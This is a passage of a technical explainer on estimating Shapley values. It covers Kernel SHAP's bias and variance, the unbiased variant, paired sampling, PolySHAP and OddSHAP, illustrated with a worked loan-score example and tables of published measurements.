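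In the loan game, h is 11/4 for coalitions of one or three features and 11/3 for pairs. The formula gives a bias of about −0.46/m for feature 1 and +0.15/m for each of the others. These biases sum to zero because every estimate satisfies the efficiency constraint. The standard deviation for feature 1 is about 5.6/√m. With 100 draws, the bias is −0.005 points and the standard deviation is 0.56. It would take an average of about 15,000 such runs to bring the standard deviation down to the size of the bias.

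The comparison between bias and standard deviation does not depend on the strength of the interactions, because doubling every residual doubles both. Nobody would make 100 draws from a game with only 14 coalitions to evaluate, but Covert and Lee also measured a bias close to zero on real prediction models after 256 draws.

### What the argument assumes

Covert and Lee could only observe the 1/√m rate for the standard deviation in experiments. Mayer and Wüthrich later proved it by showing that √m(φ̂ − φ) approaches a normal distribution, and they give its covariance matrix. They tested the result on a nonlinear game with four features, repeating the estimate 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes from 256 to 65,536. The standard deviations followed the formula closely, even at 256 draws. They also describe the bias as negligible, but their formula for it averages absolute errors, which measures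 the typical size of an error regardless of its direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the rate but provides little about bias.

*Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026) treats the corresponding result for ordinary least squares as standard theory. When both inputs and responses are random and the true relationship may not be linear, the estimate is biased but consistent, with a normal limit at the same rate. Kernel SHAP satisfies the conditions because it draws coalitions independently from one fixed distribution. Methods that draw coalitions in pairs or without replacement need a separate argument.

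The sample must also determine the coefficients, and no number of independent draws guarantees that. All m draws could be the same coalition, though less extreme failures are more likely. If every sampled coalition contains either both or neither of features 3 and 4, the regression cannot separate their coefficients. In the loan game, a single draw contains both or neither with probability 5/11, and the chance that 20 draws all do is about one in seven million.

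Mayer and Wüthrich conclude from such cases that φ̂ cannot be unbiased, since it sometimes has no single value to average. This answers Merrick and Taly's question, but only on a technicality, because a program can always choose one solution, such as the shortest, which gives the estimate a well-defined average. The bias in the two-point example is more fundamental, because a single draw always determines the slope there.

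Finally, m must be large compared with n. The argument assumes that M̂ is close to M, but M̂ has to capture how n features occur together, and it does so badly with few draws. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* shows that the error left after removing the leading, zero-average part has a mean square of at most order 1/m², multiplied by a factor that grows somewhat faster than n², so the bias is at most of order 1/m. The proof assumes that v is bounded and adds a small penalty on large coefficients so that every sample has a solution. It guarantees that the leading part dominates once m is a sufficiently large multiple of n(log n)⁴, which is about 45,000 for 100 features. This may be far more than necessary. But the theory does not rule out a noticeable bias when 100 features are explained with a few hundred evaluations, and only measurements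 can show how large it is.

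## Unbiased Kernel SHAP: what removing the bias costs

Kernel SHAP is biased because it multiplies b̂ by the inverse of Â and estimates both from the same draws. Covert and Lee noticed that only b̂ has to come from the draws. The matrix that Â estimates depends on the kernel and not on the model, so a program can calculate it exactly. Unbiased Kernel SHAP uses this exact matrix and is right on average at every sample size. But on the four datasets they tested, it needed 24 to 1,269 times as many samples as ordinary Kernel SHAP to reach the same accuracy.

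### Using the exact matrix

Let A be the average of zz′ over the whole kernel distribution. Each diagonal entry is the probability that a coalition contains a given feature. This is 1/2, because a coalition and its complement are equally likely and every feature belongs to exactly one of the two. Covert and Lee calculate the off-diagonal entries by summing over the coalition sizes. These all equal 1/2 − 1/(2H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1). In the loan game H is 11/6, so the off-diagonal entries are 5/22.

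The other ingredient still needs evaluations of v. Covert and Lee estimate it by

b̄ = (1/m) Σ z v(z) − ½ v(no features) 1

and put A and b̄ into the formula for Kernel SHAP in place of Â and b̂. The only random quantity left is b̄, and the estimate is a linear function of it. The average of a linear function is the function of the average, and b̄ is right on average, so the estimate is unbiased.

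The formula also becomes much simpler. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, a paper on estimating interactions between features, showed that the inverse of A has an explicit form too, which reduces the whole calculation to a weighted sum:

φ̄ᵢ = Δ/n + (2H/m) Σ (zᵢ − s/n) v(z)

This is the closed form for the exact Shapley values with the sum over all coalitions replaced by an average over the sample. It requires no regression, and each feature's estimate can be calculated without the others. The factors zᵢ − s/n sum to zero over the features, so the estimates always sum to Δ, as Kernel SHAP's do. The estimates also exist for every sample, even a single draw, whereas Kernel SHAP needs enough different coalitions to determine its coefficients.

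### The two-point example again

Fitting a line through the origin to the points (1,1) and (2,4) gives a slope of 1.8. If we sample one of the points at random, least squares divides its xy by its own x² and gives a slope of 1 or 2. If we instead divide by 2.5, the known average of x² over both points, the slope is 1/2.5 = 0.4 or 8/2.5 = 3.2. These two estimates average exactly 1.8, but each is off by 1.4, so the variance is 1.96, compared with 0.25 for least squares. Removing the bias takes only 0.09 off the mean squared error, while the higher variance raises the total from 0.34 to 1.96.

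Least squares does better because its numerator and denominator rise and fall together. Drawing the point at x = 2 gives a large xy, 8, but also a large x², 4, and dividing one by the other removes most of the excess. The unbiased slope divides by 2.5 instead, which leaves all of the excess in the estimate. Least squares keeps its advantage as the number of draws m grows, with its variance approaching 0.10/m while that of the unbiased slope stays at 1.96/m.

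### An additive score

The same thing happens with coalitions, most clearly when the score has no interactions. For the additive score 50 + 6x₁ + 3x₂ and the draws {1}, {2} and {3}, Kernel SHAP gives the exact Shapley values, 6, 3, 0 and 0. The unbiased estimates from the same three evaluations are 22.1, 18.4, 14.8 and −46.3.

These numbers come almost entirely from the baseline score of 50. For each coalition, the weighted sum adds part of the score to a feature's estimate if the coalition contains the feature and subtracts part of it otherwise. Feature 4 is absent from all three coalitions, so its estimate is reduced three times, each time by part of a score of 50 or more. In other samples it appears too often and its estimate is too high, and these errors cancel when averaged over all samples.

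Subtracting v(no features) from every evaluation first improves the estimates. Covert and Lee subtract it outside the sum, where it does not affect the estimate's variance. Fumagalli and colleagues subtract it inside the sum, which keeps the estimator unbiased and changes the estimates above to 6.8, 3.2, −0.5 and −0.5. These are still not exact, because the points that features 1 and 2 add are also spread unevenly over the sample. The regression removes that error as well by fitting those points.

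### The variance of both estimators

The unbiased estimator averages m independent draws, each contributing 2H u v(z), where u = z − (s/n)1 is the coalition's row with its average removed. Its variance is therefore the variance of one contribution divided by m. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023) observe in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* that the variance of a family of estimators also depends on how much the weighted values of v fluctuate.

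To get the total over all features, we need the average of ‖u‖²v(z)². The squared length of u is s(n−s)/n, and the kernel picks each size with probability proportional to 1/(s(n−s)). These factors cancel, so every coalition size counts equally:

m × total variance = 2H Σ avgₛ(v²) − D

The sum runs over coalition sizes s from 1 to n−1, and avgₛ(v²) is the mean of v² over the coalitions of size s. D is the squared distance between the Shapley values and the equal split, which is 30.75 in the loan game. The formula is exact at every sample size.

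For Kernel SHAP, the leading part of the error is M⁺ḡ. The matrix M⁺ equals 2H times P, the projection that subtracts averages, so each draw contributes 2H u e, where e is the coalition's residual from the exact fit. These contributions average zero, which gives

m × total variance ≈ 2H Σ avgₛ(e²)

when m is large. The covariance matrix that Mayer and Wüthrich derived leads to the same total. The only substantial difference between the two formulas is that one contains the squares of v and the other the squares of the residuals.

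In the loan game 2H is 11/3, and the formulas give these results:

| Estimator | Quantity squared | Mean square, size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | m × total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Residual | 7 | 20.67 | 18 | 167 |
| Unbiased, v(no features) subtracted inside the sum | Points above 50 | 11.25 | 43.17 | 113.75 | 586 |
| Unbiased, as Covert and Lee define it | Full score | 2,736.25 | 3,059.83 | 3,638.75 | 34,564 |

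Covert and Lee's unbiased estimator therefore needs about 206 times as many draws as Kernel SHAP to reach the same accuracy, and subtracting the baseline reduces this to 3.5 times. With 100 draws, the standard deviation of the estimate for feature 1, whose true value is 8, is 0.56 for Kernel SHAP, 9.4 for the unbiased estimator, and 1.2 for the unbiased estimator with the baseline subtracted.

One can subtract more than the baseline. *Adalina*, a 2026 paper on Shapley approximation, uses a general formula for unbiased Kernel SHAP that subtracts an arbitrary number λ for each feature in the coalition. The estimate stays unbiased because the subtracted amounts cancel within each coalition size. Setting λ to the equal split, Δ/n, takes only two evaluations. In the loan game the equal split is 4.75, and subtracting it together with the baseline lowers the total variance from 586/m to 235/m. The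 best λ, about 3.1, would give 94/m, less than Kernel SHAP's 167/m, but finding it requires knowing the game.

Most of the extra variance in this game can therefore be avoided while keeping the estimator unbiased. Witter and colleagues go further and subtract a function fitted to the evaluations, so their estimator's variance also depends on a residual.

The regression also does not always have the lower variance. Suppose the loan score stays at 50 unless all four features are present, when it rises by 19. Every sampled coalition then adds zero points, and the unbiased estimator with the baseline subtracted returns the correct 4.75 for each feature. If Kernel SHAP draws {1}, {2} and {3}, it fits those zeros perfectly by setting the first three coefficients to zero, and it assigns all 19 points to feature 4. Across the coalitions that can be sampled, predicting zero is more accurate than any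 linear function whose coefficients sum to 19. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the regression's advantage depends on v being at least roughly linear.

### The same choice in survey sampling

Survey statisticians face a similar choice when some members of a population are more likely to be interviewed than others. Suppose two households have incomes of 50 and 56, and an interviewer visits only one of them, the first with probability 1/4 or the second with probability 3/4. The true mean income is 53.

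The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides the observed income by its sampling probability and then by the number of households. It returns 100 or 37.3, with an expected value of 53, so it is unbiased. Its mean squared error is 736. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the sampled weights instead of the known number of households. After one interview, it returns the observed income, 50 or 56. Its expected value is 54.5, so it has a bias of 1.5, but its mean squared error is 9.

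*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* identifies unbiased Kernel SHAP as a Horvitz–Thompson estimator and several other Shapley estimators as Hájek-type, because they average separately within groups of coalitions, such as those with and without feature i. In its analysis, these estimators and Kernel SHAP itself behave in large samples as if they subtracted some function from v and sampled only the remainder. That function is zero for Horvitz–Thompson, is determined by the grouping for a Hájek-type estimator, and is the best linear fit for Kernel SHAP. Knowing A exactly does not help because the regression subtracts the linear fit only when A is estimated from the same draws.

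### Covert and Lee's measurements

Covert and Lee compared the estimators on four datasets. They trained ensembles of decision trees on census income, bank marketing and German credit data, and a logistic regression on breast cancer data with 100 genes as features. For each dataset they explained 100 predictions, running every estimator 100 times on each with 2,048 samples per run. They used the average variance to calculate how many samples each estimator would need to reach the same error.

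The table gives these numbers relative to the fastest estimator they tested, which was Kernel SHAP with every coalition paired with its complement.

| Dataset | Unbiased | Kernel SHAP | Unbiased ÷ Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 380.63 | 12.74 | 30 |
| Bank marketing | 176.45 | 7.41 | 24 |
| German credit | 17,437.44 | 13.74 | 1,269 |
| Breast cancer | 90.40 | 2.49 | 36 |

A large baseline value probably explains why the German credit result is so much worse than the others. Pairing each coalition with its complement cancels any constant in v, and it reduced the unbiased estimator's figure from 17,437 to 422, which supports this explanation. These ratios therefore measure how much worse Covert and Lee's particular formula performs. Subtracting v(no features) inside the sum would probably have lowered them, perhaps by a lot.

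The calculation treats all error as variance, so it needs separate evidence that the bias is small. Covert and Lee provided this for three of the datasets, again with 100 predictions and 100 runs, but with 256 samples per run:

| Dataset | Unbiased: squared bias | Unbiased: variance | Kernel SHAP: squared bias | Kernel SHAP: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.0002 | 0.0208 | 0.0000 | 0.0007 |
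| Bank marketing | 0.0001 | 0.0125 | 0.0000 | 0.0006 |
| German credit | 0.0026 | 0.2561 | 0.0000 | 0.0002 |

The unbiased estimator has the larger measured bias, which Covert and Lee attribute to estimation error. The numbers fit this explanation. Averaging 100 runs leaves a hundredth of the variance of a single run, and a hundredth of 0.0208, 0.0125 and 0.2561 is 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0.0026 to four decimals, matching the table.

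Kernel SHAP's squared bias is rounded to four decimals in the table, so a value just under 0.00005 would appear as zero, even though it would be about a quarter of the variance on German credit. The table therefore doesn't prove that bias is a negligible share of Kernel SHAP's error, but the total error, bias included, is still far smaller than the unbiased estimator's.

The bias measurements leave out the breast cancer data, which have the most features. Chen and colleagues later measured the regression's bias on a dataset with 280 features. At 500 samples its squared bias was 5,141, compared with 811 for adding features in random orders, and at 100,000 samples the figures were 10.2 and 2.1. Adding features in random orders is unbiased, so the 811 must be noise left after averaging 100 runs, and much of the 5,141 may be noise too. Either way, the regression was a poor choice with fewer than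 twice as many samples as features. Chen and colleagues did not include unbiased Kernel SHAP in this comparison.

### What an unbiased estimate offers

The main benefit of the unbiased estimator is its simple and complete theory. Covert and Lee proved that its variance falls in proportion to 1/m. The central limit theorem also applies directly, because the estimate is an average of independent terms. To get a confidence interval, a program only has to track the variance of those terms as it draws them.

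Fumagalli and colleagues add a guarantee that does not rely on a normal approximation. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an error larger than ε after m draws is at most σ²/(mε²), where σ² is the variance of one draw's contribution. For feature 1 in the loan game, with the baseline subtracted, σ² is 139, so about 2,800 draws guarantee an error below one point with 95% probability. Under the normal approximation, about 530 would be enough. In practice σ² is unknown and has to be estimated, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

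The variance can be used to decide when to stop sampling. Covert and Lee propose stopping when the largest standard deviation among the features falls below a fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest estimates, and they suggest t = 0.01. In the loan game the gap is 6 points, so every standard deviation must fall below 0.06. Unbiased Kernel SHAP needs about 48,000 draws to reach this precision with the baseline subtracted and 2.4 million without, while Kernel SHAP needs about 16,000. Because the variance falls as 1/m, the standard deviations and the gap can also be used early in a run to predict how many draws it will need.

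This rule has a weakness when all the attributions are similar. The gap is then close to zero, so the rule requires very high precision to separate features that hardly differ.

Unbiasedness also matters when many estimates are averaged, such as attributions for thousands of loan applicants with only 100 draws each. In the loan game, Kernel SHAP's squared bias, summed over the four features, is about 0.28/m². If every estimate had this bias, the unbiased estimator with the baseline subtracted would become more accurate than Kernel SHAP after averaging about 150,000 estimates of 100 draws each. Covert and Lee's version would need about 12 million. Few analyses are that large, and biases that differ in sign between applicants would partly cancel.

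Training a neural network to predict Shapley values is another way of combining many estimates. Zhang and colleagues' method, SimSHAP, uses unbiased estimates as training targets so that the network can later explain a prediction in a single step. With a squared-error loss, noise that averages zero adds a constant to the expected loss and does not change which network is best, whereas bias in the targets would. Noisy targets can still make the trained network less accurate. In their experiments, sampling more coalitions per target improved the network's accuracy, with diminishing returns.

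### Error bars for ordinary Kernel SHAP

Covert and Lee recommend ordinary Kernel SHAP in practice because it converges faster. They had no formula for its variance, so they estimated it from smaller regressions. While a program collects m draws for the final estimate, it also runs a separate regression on each successive batch of k draws. The variance across these batch estimates gives the variance at sample size k, and multiplying by k/m gives the variance at m. With 10,000 draws in batches of 100, for example, the program computes the variance across 100 small regressions and divides it by 100. The extra regressions need no further evaluations of v.

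The method assumes that the variance is already proportional to 1/m at the batch size. Covert and Lee checked this by multiplying the measured variance by the number of samples, and the product stayed roughly constant. Batches that are too small could still give misleading results, since a regression with barely enough samples can be unusually unstable. Their forecasts with the method of how many samples a run would need were too high at first and became more accurate as samples accumulated.

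Mayer and Wüthrich's formula now offers a more direct way. It needs two matrices, which a program can estimate from the draws it already has, using the fitted coefficients to calculate the residuals. But Mayer and Wüthrich tested the formula only with matrices calculated from the full game, so estimated matrices may give less accurate results in small samples.

Both methods assume independent draws. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement*, proposes variance estimates for a version of Kernel SHAP that never draws the same coalition twice. The estimates use finite-population methods, which account for the variance falling to zero once the sample contains every coalition.

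### When each evaluation is itself random

Some explanations describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset instead of one prediction. SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, divides a model's predictive performance among its features. Its v(S) is the negative of the model's average loss when given only the features in S. A related method, Shapley Effects, measures that loss against the full model's predictions instead of the true labels. For both methods, one exact evaluation of v requires a pass through the entire dataset.

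Covert and Lee avoid this by drawing a coalition and a data row together and calculating the loss on that row alone. They call this a stochastic cooperative game because the value of a coalition is random. Only v(no features) and v(all features) still need the full dataset. The loss on a random row equals v(S) on average, so the unbiased estimator stays unbiased and the regression stays consistent.

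They tested SAGE on the breast cancer data and Shapley Effects on the bank data. The versions that calculated each v(S) over the full dataset were too slow to run to convergence, while the versions that used random rows were much faster. The regression was again often faster than the unbiased estimator, but for SAGE with paired sampling the unbiased estimator was slightly faster.

The variance formulas suggest a reason. The loss varies from row to row, and no function of the coalition can reproduce that variation, so it remains in the residuals and adds the same amount to the variance of both estimators. If every evaluation in the loan game had random noise with a variance of 1,000, the totals would rise from 167/m and 586/m to 11,167/m and 11,586/m. The regression's advantage would shrink from a factor of 3.5 to about 4%. With a gap that small, minor differences between the estimators can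 determine which is faster.

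## Paired sampling: evaluating each coalition with its complement

Paired sampling is a small change to Kernel SHAP or its unbiased version. Whenever the program draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, which contains all the other features. In the loan game, drawing {1} means also evaluating {2,3,4}. The two coalitions have the same kernel weight, so each still appears with the right frequency, and the unbiased version stays unbiased. But m evaluations now provide only m/2 independent draws, so pairing helps only if a pair improves the estimates more than two independent draws would.

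Pairing usually helps in practice. Covert and Lee, who proposed it for Kernel SHAP, found that it reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of nine on average. They proved a partial result for the unbiased estimator but none for the regression estimator, and a general explanation came only in 2026.

### The theorem for the unbiased estimator

With k pairs, the estimate of b in unbiased Kernel SHAP becomes

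b̌ = (1/2k) Σ [z v(z) + (1 − z) v(1 − z) − v(no features) 1]

Each term averages a coalition's contribution with its complement's. Averaging two random quantities reduces the variance most when their errors tend to have opposite signs. Statisticians call the use of such pairs antithetic sampling.

Theorem 1 of Covert and Lee compares k pairs with 2k single draws, so both sides use the same number of evaluations:

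Cov(single draws) − Cov(pairs) = (1/2k) C G C′, with G = −Cov(z v(z), (1 − z) v(1 − z))

Here C is 2H times the projection P, and it converts errors in b into errors in the attributions. If G is positive semidefinite, meaning that a′Ga ≥ 0 for every vector a, pairing cannot raise the variance of any attribution.

Not every game satisfies this condition, but Covert and Lee prove a weaker one for all games, that the diagonal entries of G are never negative. Feature i belongs to either a coalition or its complement, so the product of their contributions to entry i of b is always zero. The covariance of these contributions is therefore minus the product of their averages. The averages are equal by symmetry, so the diagonal entry of G is a square.

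This does not imply, as they conclude, that pairing lowers the variance of every attribution. The diagonal of G describes the entries of b, while the attributions depend on differences between those entries. Consider a model that outputs +1 when an odd number of the features 2, 3 and 4 are present and −1 otherwise. A coalition and its complement always have opposite outputs. They also have opposite factors zᵢ − s/n in the unbiased estimator's weighted sum, so their contributions to every attribution are identical. The second evaluation therefore adds no information, and pairing doubles the variance of every attribution for the same number of model evaluations.

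We can get a more useful condition by considering only vectors a whose entries sum to zero, since C involves no others. For these,

a′Ga = E[(a′z)² v(z) v(1 − z)] + (a′E[z v(z)])²

The last term is a square, so pairing cannot make the estimate worse if v has the same sign on every coalition as on its complement. This condition holds in the loan game, where all scores are positive. *Adalina* also derives a necessary and sufficient condition for pairing to lower the mean squared error, which exactly predicted the outcomes in its experiments.

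### Three pairs from the loan game

In Kernel SHAP, a pair adds two rows to the regression. Let t be the sum of the coefficients of the features in S. The efficiency constraint then makes the complement's sum Δ − t, and the value of t that best fits both rows is

t = ½ [v(S) − v(no features)] + ½ [v(all features) − v(complement of S)]

The first bracket is what the features in S add when they join first, and the second is what they add when they join last. The best fit to a pair is the average of these two amounts.

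| Pair | Points added first | Points added last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} and {2,3,4} | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| {2} and {1,3,4} | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| {3} and {1,2,4} | 0 | 6 | 3 |

These averages are the coefficients of features 1, 2 and 3. They already sum to 19, which leaves 0 for feature 4. The estimate is (8, 8, 3, 0), compared with the true values (8, 7, 2, 2).

If we delete the three-way term 6x₂x₃x₄ from the score, the same pairs give the exact Shapley values, (8, 5, 0, 0). Without the complements, the coalitions {1}, {2} and {3} would give (6, 3, 0, 4).

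Pairing handles the interaction between features 1 and 2 correctly because feature 1 gets none of the interaction's 4 points when it joins first and all of them when it joins last, which averages to half, its Shapley share. In a three-way interaction, a single feature also gets half on average, but its Shapley share is a third. Features 2 and 3 therefore each get 3 of the 6 points instead of 2, and feature 4 gets none.

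Mayer and Wüthrich proved the general result that if no interaction involves more than two features, any n − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements give the exact Shapley values. Including the empty and full coalitions, that takes 2n evaluations, or 200 for a model with 100 features. But pairing doubles the minimum sample needed to determine the coefficients, from n − 1 coalitions with single draws to 2(n − 1). Once we subtract the averages, a complement's row is the original row with its sign reversed, so it does not help to determine them.

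They also proved a similar result for adding features in a random order. One order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features. This is a special case of paired regression. With four features, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 passes through {1}, {1,2} and {1,2,3}, and the reverse order passes through their complements. Regression on these three pairs gives the same estimates as the two orders.

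Unlike arbitrary pairs, an order and its reverse keep an interaction from affecting the estimates of features outside it. In the full loan game, the pairs built on {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4} give the estimate (9.5, 6.5, 1.5, 1.5), which is off by 1.5 for feature 1 even though that feature has no part in the three-way interaction. Any order and its reverse would give feature 1 exactly 8, because only interactions that contain a feature affect its marginal contributions. Mayer and Wüthrich prove a related property of paired orders for groups of features that do not interact with each other, and show by example that paired Kernel SHAP lacks it. But one order and its reverse take about 2n evaluations, while a single pair takes two. In Mayer and Wüthrich's example with ten features, paired Kernel SHAP was more accurate than paired orders for the same number of evaluations.

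### Odd and even parts

The proof for two-way interactions doesn't explain why pairing helps with models that have larger ones. Fumagalli and colleagues gave the general reason in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any value function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when we replace a coalition by its complement, and an even part, which stays the same:

- v_odd(S) = ½ [v(S) − v(complement of S)]
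- v_even(S) = ½ [v(S) + v(complement of S)]

The coalitions {1} and {2,3,4} have loan scores of 56 and 59. The even part is 57.5 for both, and the odd part is −1.5 for {1} and +1.5 for {2,3,4}.

Shapley values depend only on the odd part. The Shapley formula for feature i multiplies the value of a coalition of size s that contains i by 1/(n C(n−1, s−1)), and the value of its complement by −1/(n C(n−1, n−s)). The two binomial coefficients are equal, so each pair enters the formula only through the difference between its two values, which is twice the odd part.

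Paired regression also uses only this difference. If a fitted function has errors a and b on the two coalitions, then

a² + b² = 2 [(a − b)/2]² + 2 [(a + b)/2]²

The first term is the error in the odd part and the second is the error in the even part. A linear function that satisfies the two constraints has a constant even part, the average of v(no features) and v(all features), whatever its coefficients are. In the loan game that average is 59.5. The coefficients can change only the odd error, so the regression fits only the odd part of v.

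A single draw mixes the odd and even parts. The score of {1} is 3.5 points below 59.5, with 1.5 points due to the odd part and 2 to the even part. For a linear function, the odd part on {1} is the coefficient of feature 1 minus 9.5, which is half the total to be divided. Fitting the odd part alone therefore gives 9.5 − 1.5 = 8, while fitting the single score gives 9.5 − 3.5 = 6. The even part does not affect the Shapley values, but here it lowers the estimate by 2 points.

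The theorem applies to any weights that are equal for a coalition and its complement, and to any class of functions that contains the odd and even parts of its members. It therefore also covers polynomial regression and Leverage SHAP. Musco and Witter's earlier, simpler intuition, that pairing includes every feature in the same number of sampled coalitions, is correct but doesn't explain why two-way interactions cause no error.

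The split explains this because the odd part of x₁x₂ is ½(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is linear, so a linear regression can fit it exactly. The split also shows that paired Kernel SHAP is exact for more games than Mayer and Wüthrich identified. They suggest testing for interactions of more than two features by checking whether different sets of pairs give different estimates. But matching estimates show only that the odd part is linear, so the test can miss such interactions. For example, suppose a model with four features outputs 1 for coalitions of even size and 0 for the rest. All four features interact, but every coalition has the same output as its complement, so every set of pairs correctly gives estimates of zero.

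### What pairing does to variance and bias

With pairs, only the odd parts of v and of the residuals e remain in the variance formulas, but we have to double the result because there are half as many independent draws:

- Unbiased: m × total variance = 2 [2H Σ avgₛ(v_odd²) − D]
- Kernel SHAP: m × total variance ≈ 4H Σ avgₛ(e_odd²)

As before, D is the squared distance between the Shapley values and the equal split, and the second formula holds for large samples. In the loan game, the totals are:

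| Estimator | Single draws | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, as Covert and Lee define it | 34,564 | 379 |
| Unbiased, v(no features) subtracted first | 586 | 379 |
| Unbiased, equal split subtracted as well | 235 | 153 |
| Kernel SHAP | 167 | 18 |

With paired sampling, the first two rows have the same result because the baseline score of 50 is part of the even component, so subtracting it makes no difference. Subtracting the equal split still helps because that function has an odd part.

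Kernel SHAP gains the most from pairing, by a factor of about nine. Its residuals in this game are all negative, and the residuals of a coalition and its complement never differ by more than 2, so the residuals are mostly even. Their mean squares add up to 45.67 over the three coalition sizes, and the odd part accounts for only 2.5 of that.

In large samples, pairing improves Kernel SHAP exactly when the odd part of the residuals has a smaller total mean square than the even part. The model with outputs of +1 and −1 does not meet this condition, since its residuals are entirely odd. For that model, k pairs give exactly the same estimate as k single draws but require twice as many model evaluations. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that k pairs are never worse than k single draws in large samples, but their theorem does not rule out pairing doubling the variance when the number of evaluations is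 the same.

Pairing does not reduce Kernel SHAP's bias. In the approximation for the bias, the even part of the residuals cancels between complements with or without pairing, so only the odd part matters. But pairing halves the number of independent draws for a given number of evaluations. For feature 1, the bias is about −0.46 divided by the number of independent draws, so 100 evaluations give −0.005 with single draws and −0.009 with 50 pairs. Pairing also reduces the standard deviation from 0.56 to 0.17.

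This is an excellent trade for a single explanation, because squared bias is still only about 0.3% of the mean squared error. But if we average many runs of 100 evaluations each, the bias is as large as the standard deviation of the average after about 330 runs, compared with 15,000 without pairing.

### Measured gains

In the sample requirements that Covert and Lee measured on their four datasets, dividing the figure without pairing by the figure with it gives these gains:

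| Dataset | Gain for the unbiased estimator | Gain for Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Bank marketing | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| German credit | 41.3 | 13.7 |
| Breast cancer | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The average for Kernel SHAP is 9.1. On every dataset except German credit, pairing helped the regression more than it helped the unbiased estimator, so it widened the gap between them. With pairs, the unbiased estimator needed 40 to 422 times as many samples as Kernel SHAP. Pairing removes the even part of v, but the unbiased estimator still has to average out the large linear part, which the regression fits.

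Musco and Witter tested pairing on more datasets by removing it from Leverage SHAP, their variant of Kernel SHAP that samples every coalition size equally often. Each method had 10n evaluations. The table gives the mean squared error over 100 runs, relative to the squared size of the true Shapley values.

| Dataset | Features | Kernel SHAP, single | Kernel SHAP, pairs | Leverage SHAP, single | Leverage SHAP, pairs |
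|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 0.0300 | 0.000688 | 0.0124 | 0.000249 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.0592 | 0.00376 | 0.0328 | 0.00227 |
| Adult | 12 | 0.0596 | 0.00635 | 0.0425 | 0.00416 |
| Correlated | 60 | 0.0471 | 0.0105 | 0.0308 | 0.00662 |
| Independent | 60 | 0.0269 | 0.00425 | 0.0161 | 0.00257 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0542 | 0.00772 | 0.0332 | 0.00505 |
| Communities | 101 | 0.118 | 0.0257 | 0.0672 | 0.0139 |

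Dropping pairing raises Leverage SHAP's mean error from 0.000249 to 0.0124 on California, a factor of 50, and from 0.0139 to 0.0672 on Communities, a factor of about 5. Pairing also matters more than the choice between the two sampling rules, since Kernel SHAP with pairs is more accurate than Leverage SHAP without them on all seven datasets. In the wider experiment, with 5n to 160n evaluations, pairing reduces the error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size.

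### PolySHAP: adding interaction terms

A linear function cannot reproduce interactions, so Fumagalli and colleagues include them in the regression in *PolySHAP*. The fitted function has a coefficient for each feature and for each interaction the user chooses to include. An interaction's coefficient counts only when all of its features are present. To get Shapley values, the method divides each interaction's coefficient equally among its features and adds each share to that feature's own coefficient.

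In the loan game, suppose we include interaction terms for {1,2} and {2,3,4}. The values of the coalitions {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} and {1,2} then determine the coefficients of the corresponding terms, which are 6, 3, 0, 0 and 4. The efficiency constraint sets the coefficient of {2,3,4} to 6. Splitting each interaction coefficient equally among its features gives the exact Shapley values, (8, 7, 2, 2).

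We knew which interactions to include, but PolySHAP is consistent even if we choose the wrong ones. Every linear function is an allowed polynomial, so finding the best polynomial approximation to v and then the best linear approximation to that polynomial gives the same coefficients, the Shapley values, as approximating v directly with a linear function.

The number of terms limits the method. With 101 features there are 5,050 possible two-way interactions and 166,650 three-way ones. The regression needs more evaluations than it has terms, and its running time grows with the square of the number of terms or faster. PolySHAP can leave out some of the interactions of a given size, which helps when evaluations are scarce.

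The experiments covered 15 explanation problems with 8 to 101 features, including image and language models. Adding interactions consistently made the estimates more accurate with single draws, but adding all the two-way interactions changed nothing with pairs. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, whenever the sample determines all the coefficients, paired Kernel SHAP gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as a paired regression with every two-way term. Paired Kernel SHAP gets the benefit of those terms without fitting them, so it needs far fewer evaluations.

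They also found that adding four-way terms to a paired regression with three-way terms made no difference, and they conjectured that the pattern continues for larger terms. *An Odd Estimator* later proved the conjecture. Raising the maximum term size from an odd number to the next even number enlarges only the even part of the fitted function. A paired regression fits that part separately, and it has no effect on the Shapley values.

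With paired sampling, PolySHAP is therefore useful only once it includes three-way interactions. With these included, it gave the most accurate estimates on five tabular problems with 8 to 30 features. On problems with 60 or more features, the budget of at most 20,000 evaluations allowed only a small fraction of the three-way terms, and the improvements were modest.

### OddSHAP: fitting only the odd part

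OddSHAP, the algorithm that Fumagalli and colleagues propose in *An Odd Estimator*, uses fewer terms by leaving out the even ones. It can't do this with PolySHAP's product terms, which are neither odd nor even, so it uses Fourier terms instead. The Fourier term for a set of features T equals +1 if a coalition contains an even number of the features in T and −1 if it contains an odd number. Taking the coalition's complement reverses the term's sign if T has an odd number of features and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so every Fourier term is either odd or even.

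Written this way, the loan score has ten terms, five of them odd. Four of the odd terms are for single features, with coefficients −4, −3.25, −0.75 and −0.75 for features 1 to 4. The fifth is for {2,3,4}, with coefficient −0.75. To get a feature's Shapley value, we divide the coefficient of each odd term that contains it by the number of features in the term, add the results and multiply by −2. For feature 2 this gives −2 × (−3.25 − 0.25) = 7.

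The term for {2,3,4} is thus the only source of error in paired Kernel SHAP for this game. If we add that term to the regression, evaluating each of the four single features with its complement is enough for an exact answer.

For a real model the important terms are unknown, and OddSHAP searches for them in three steps:

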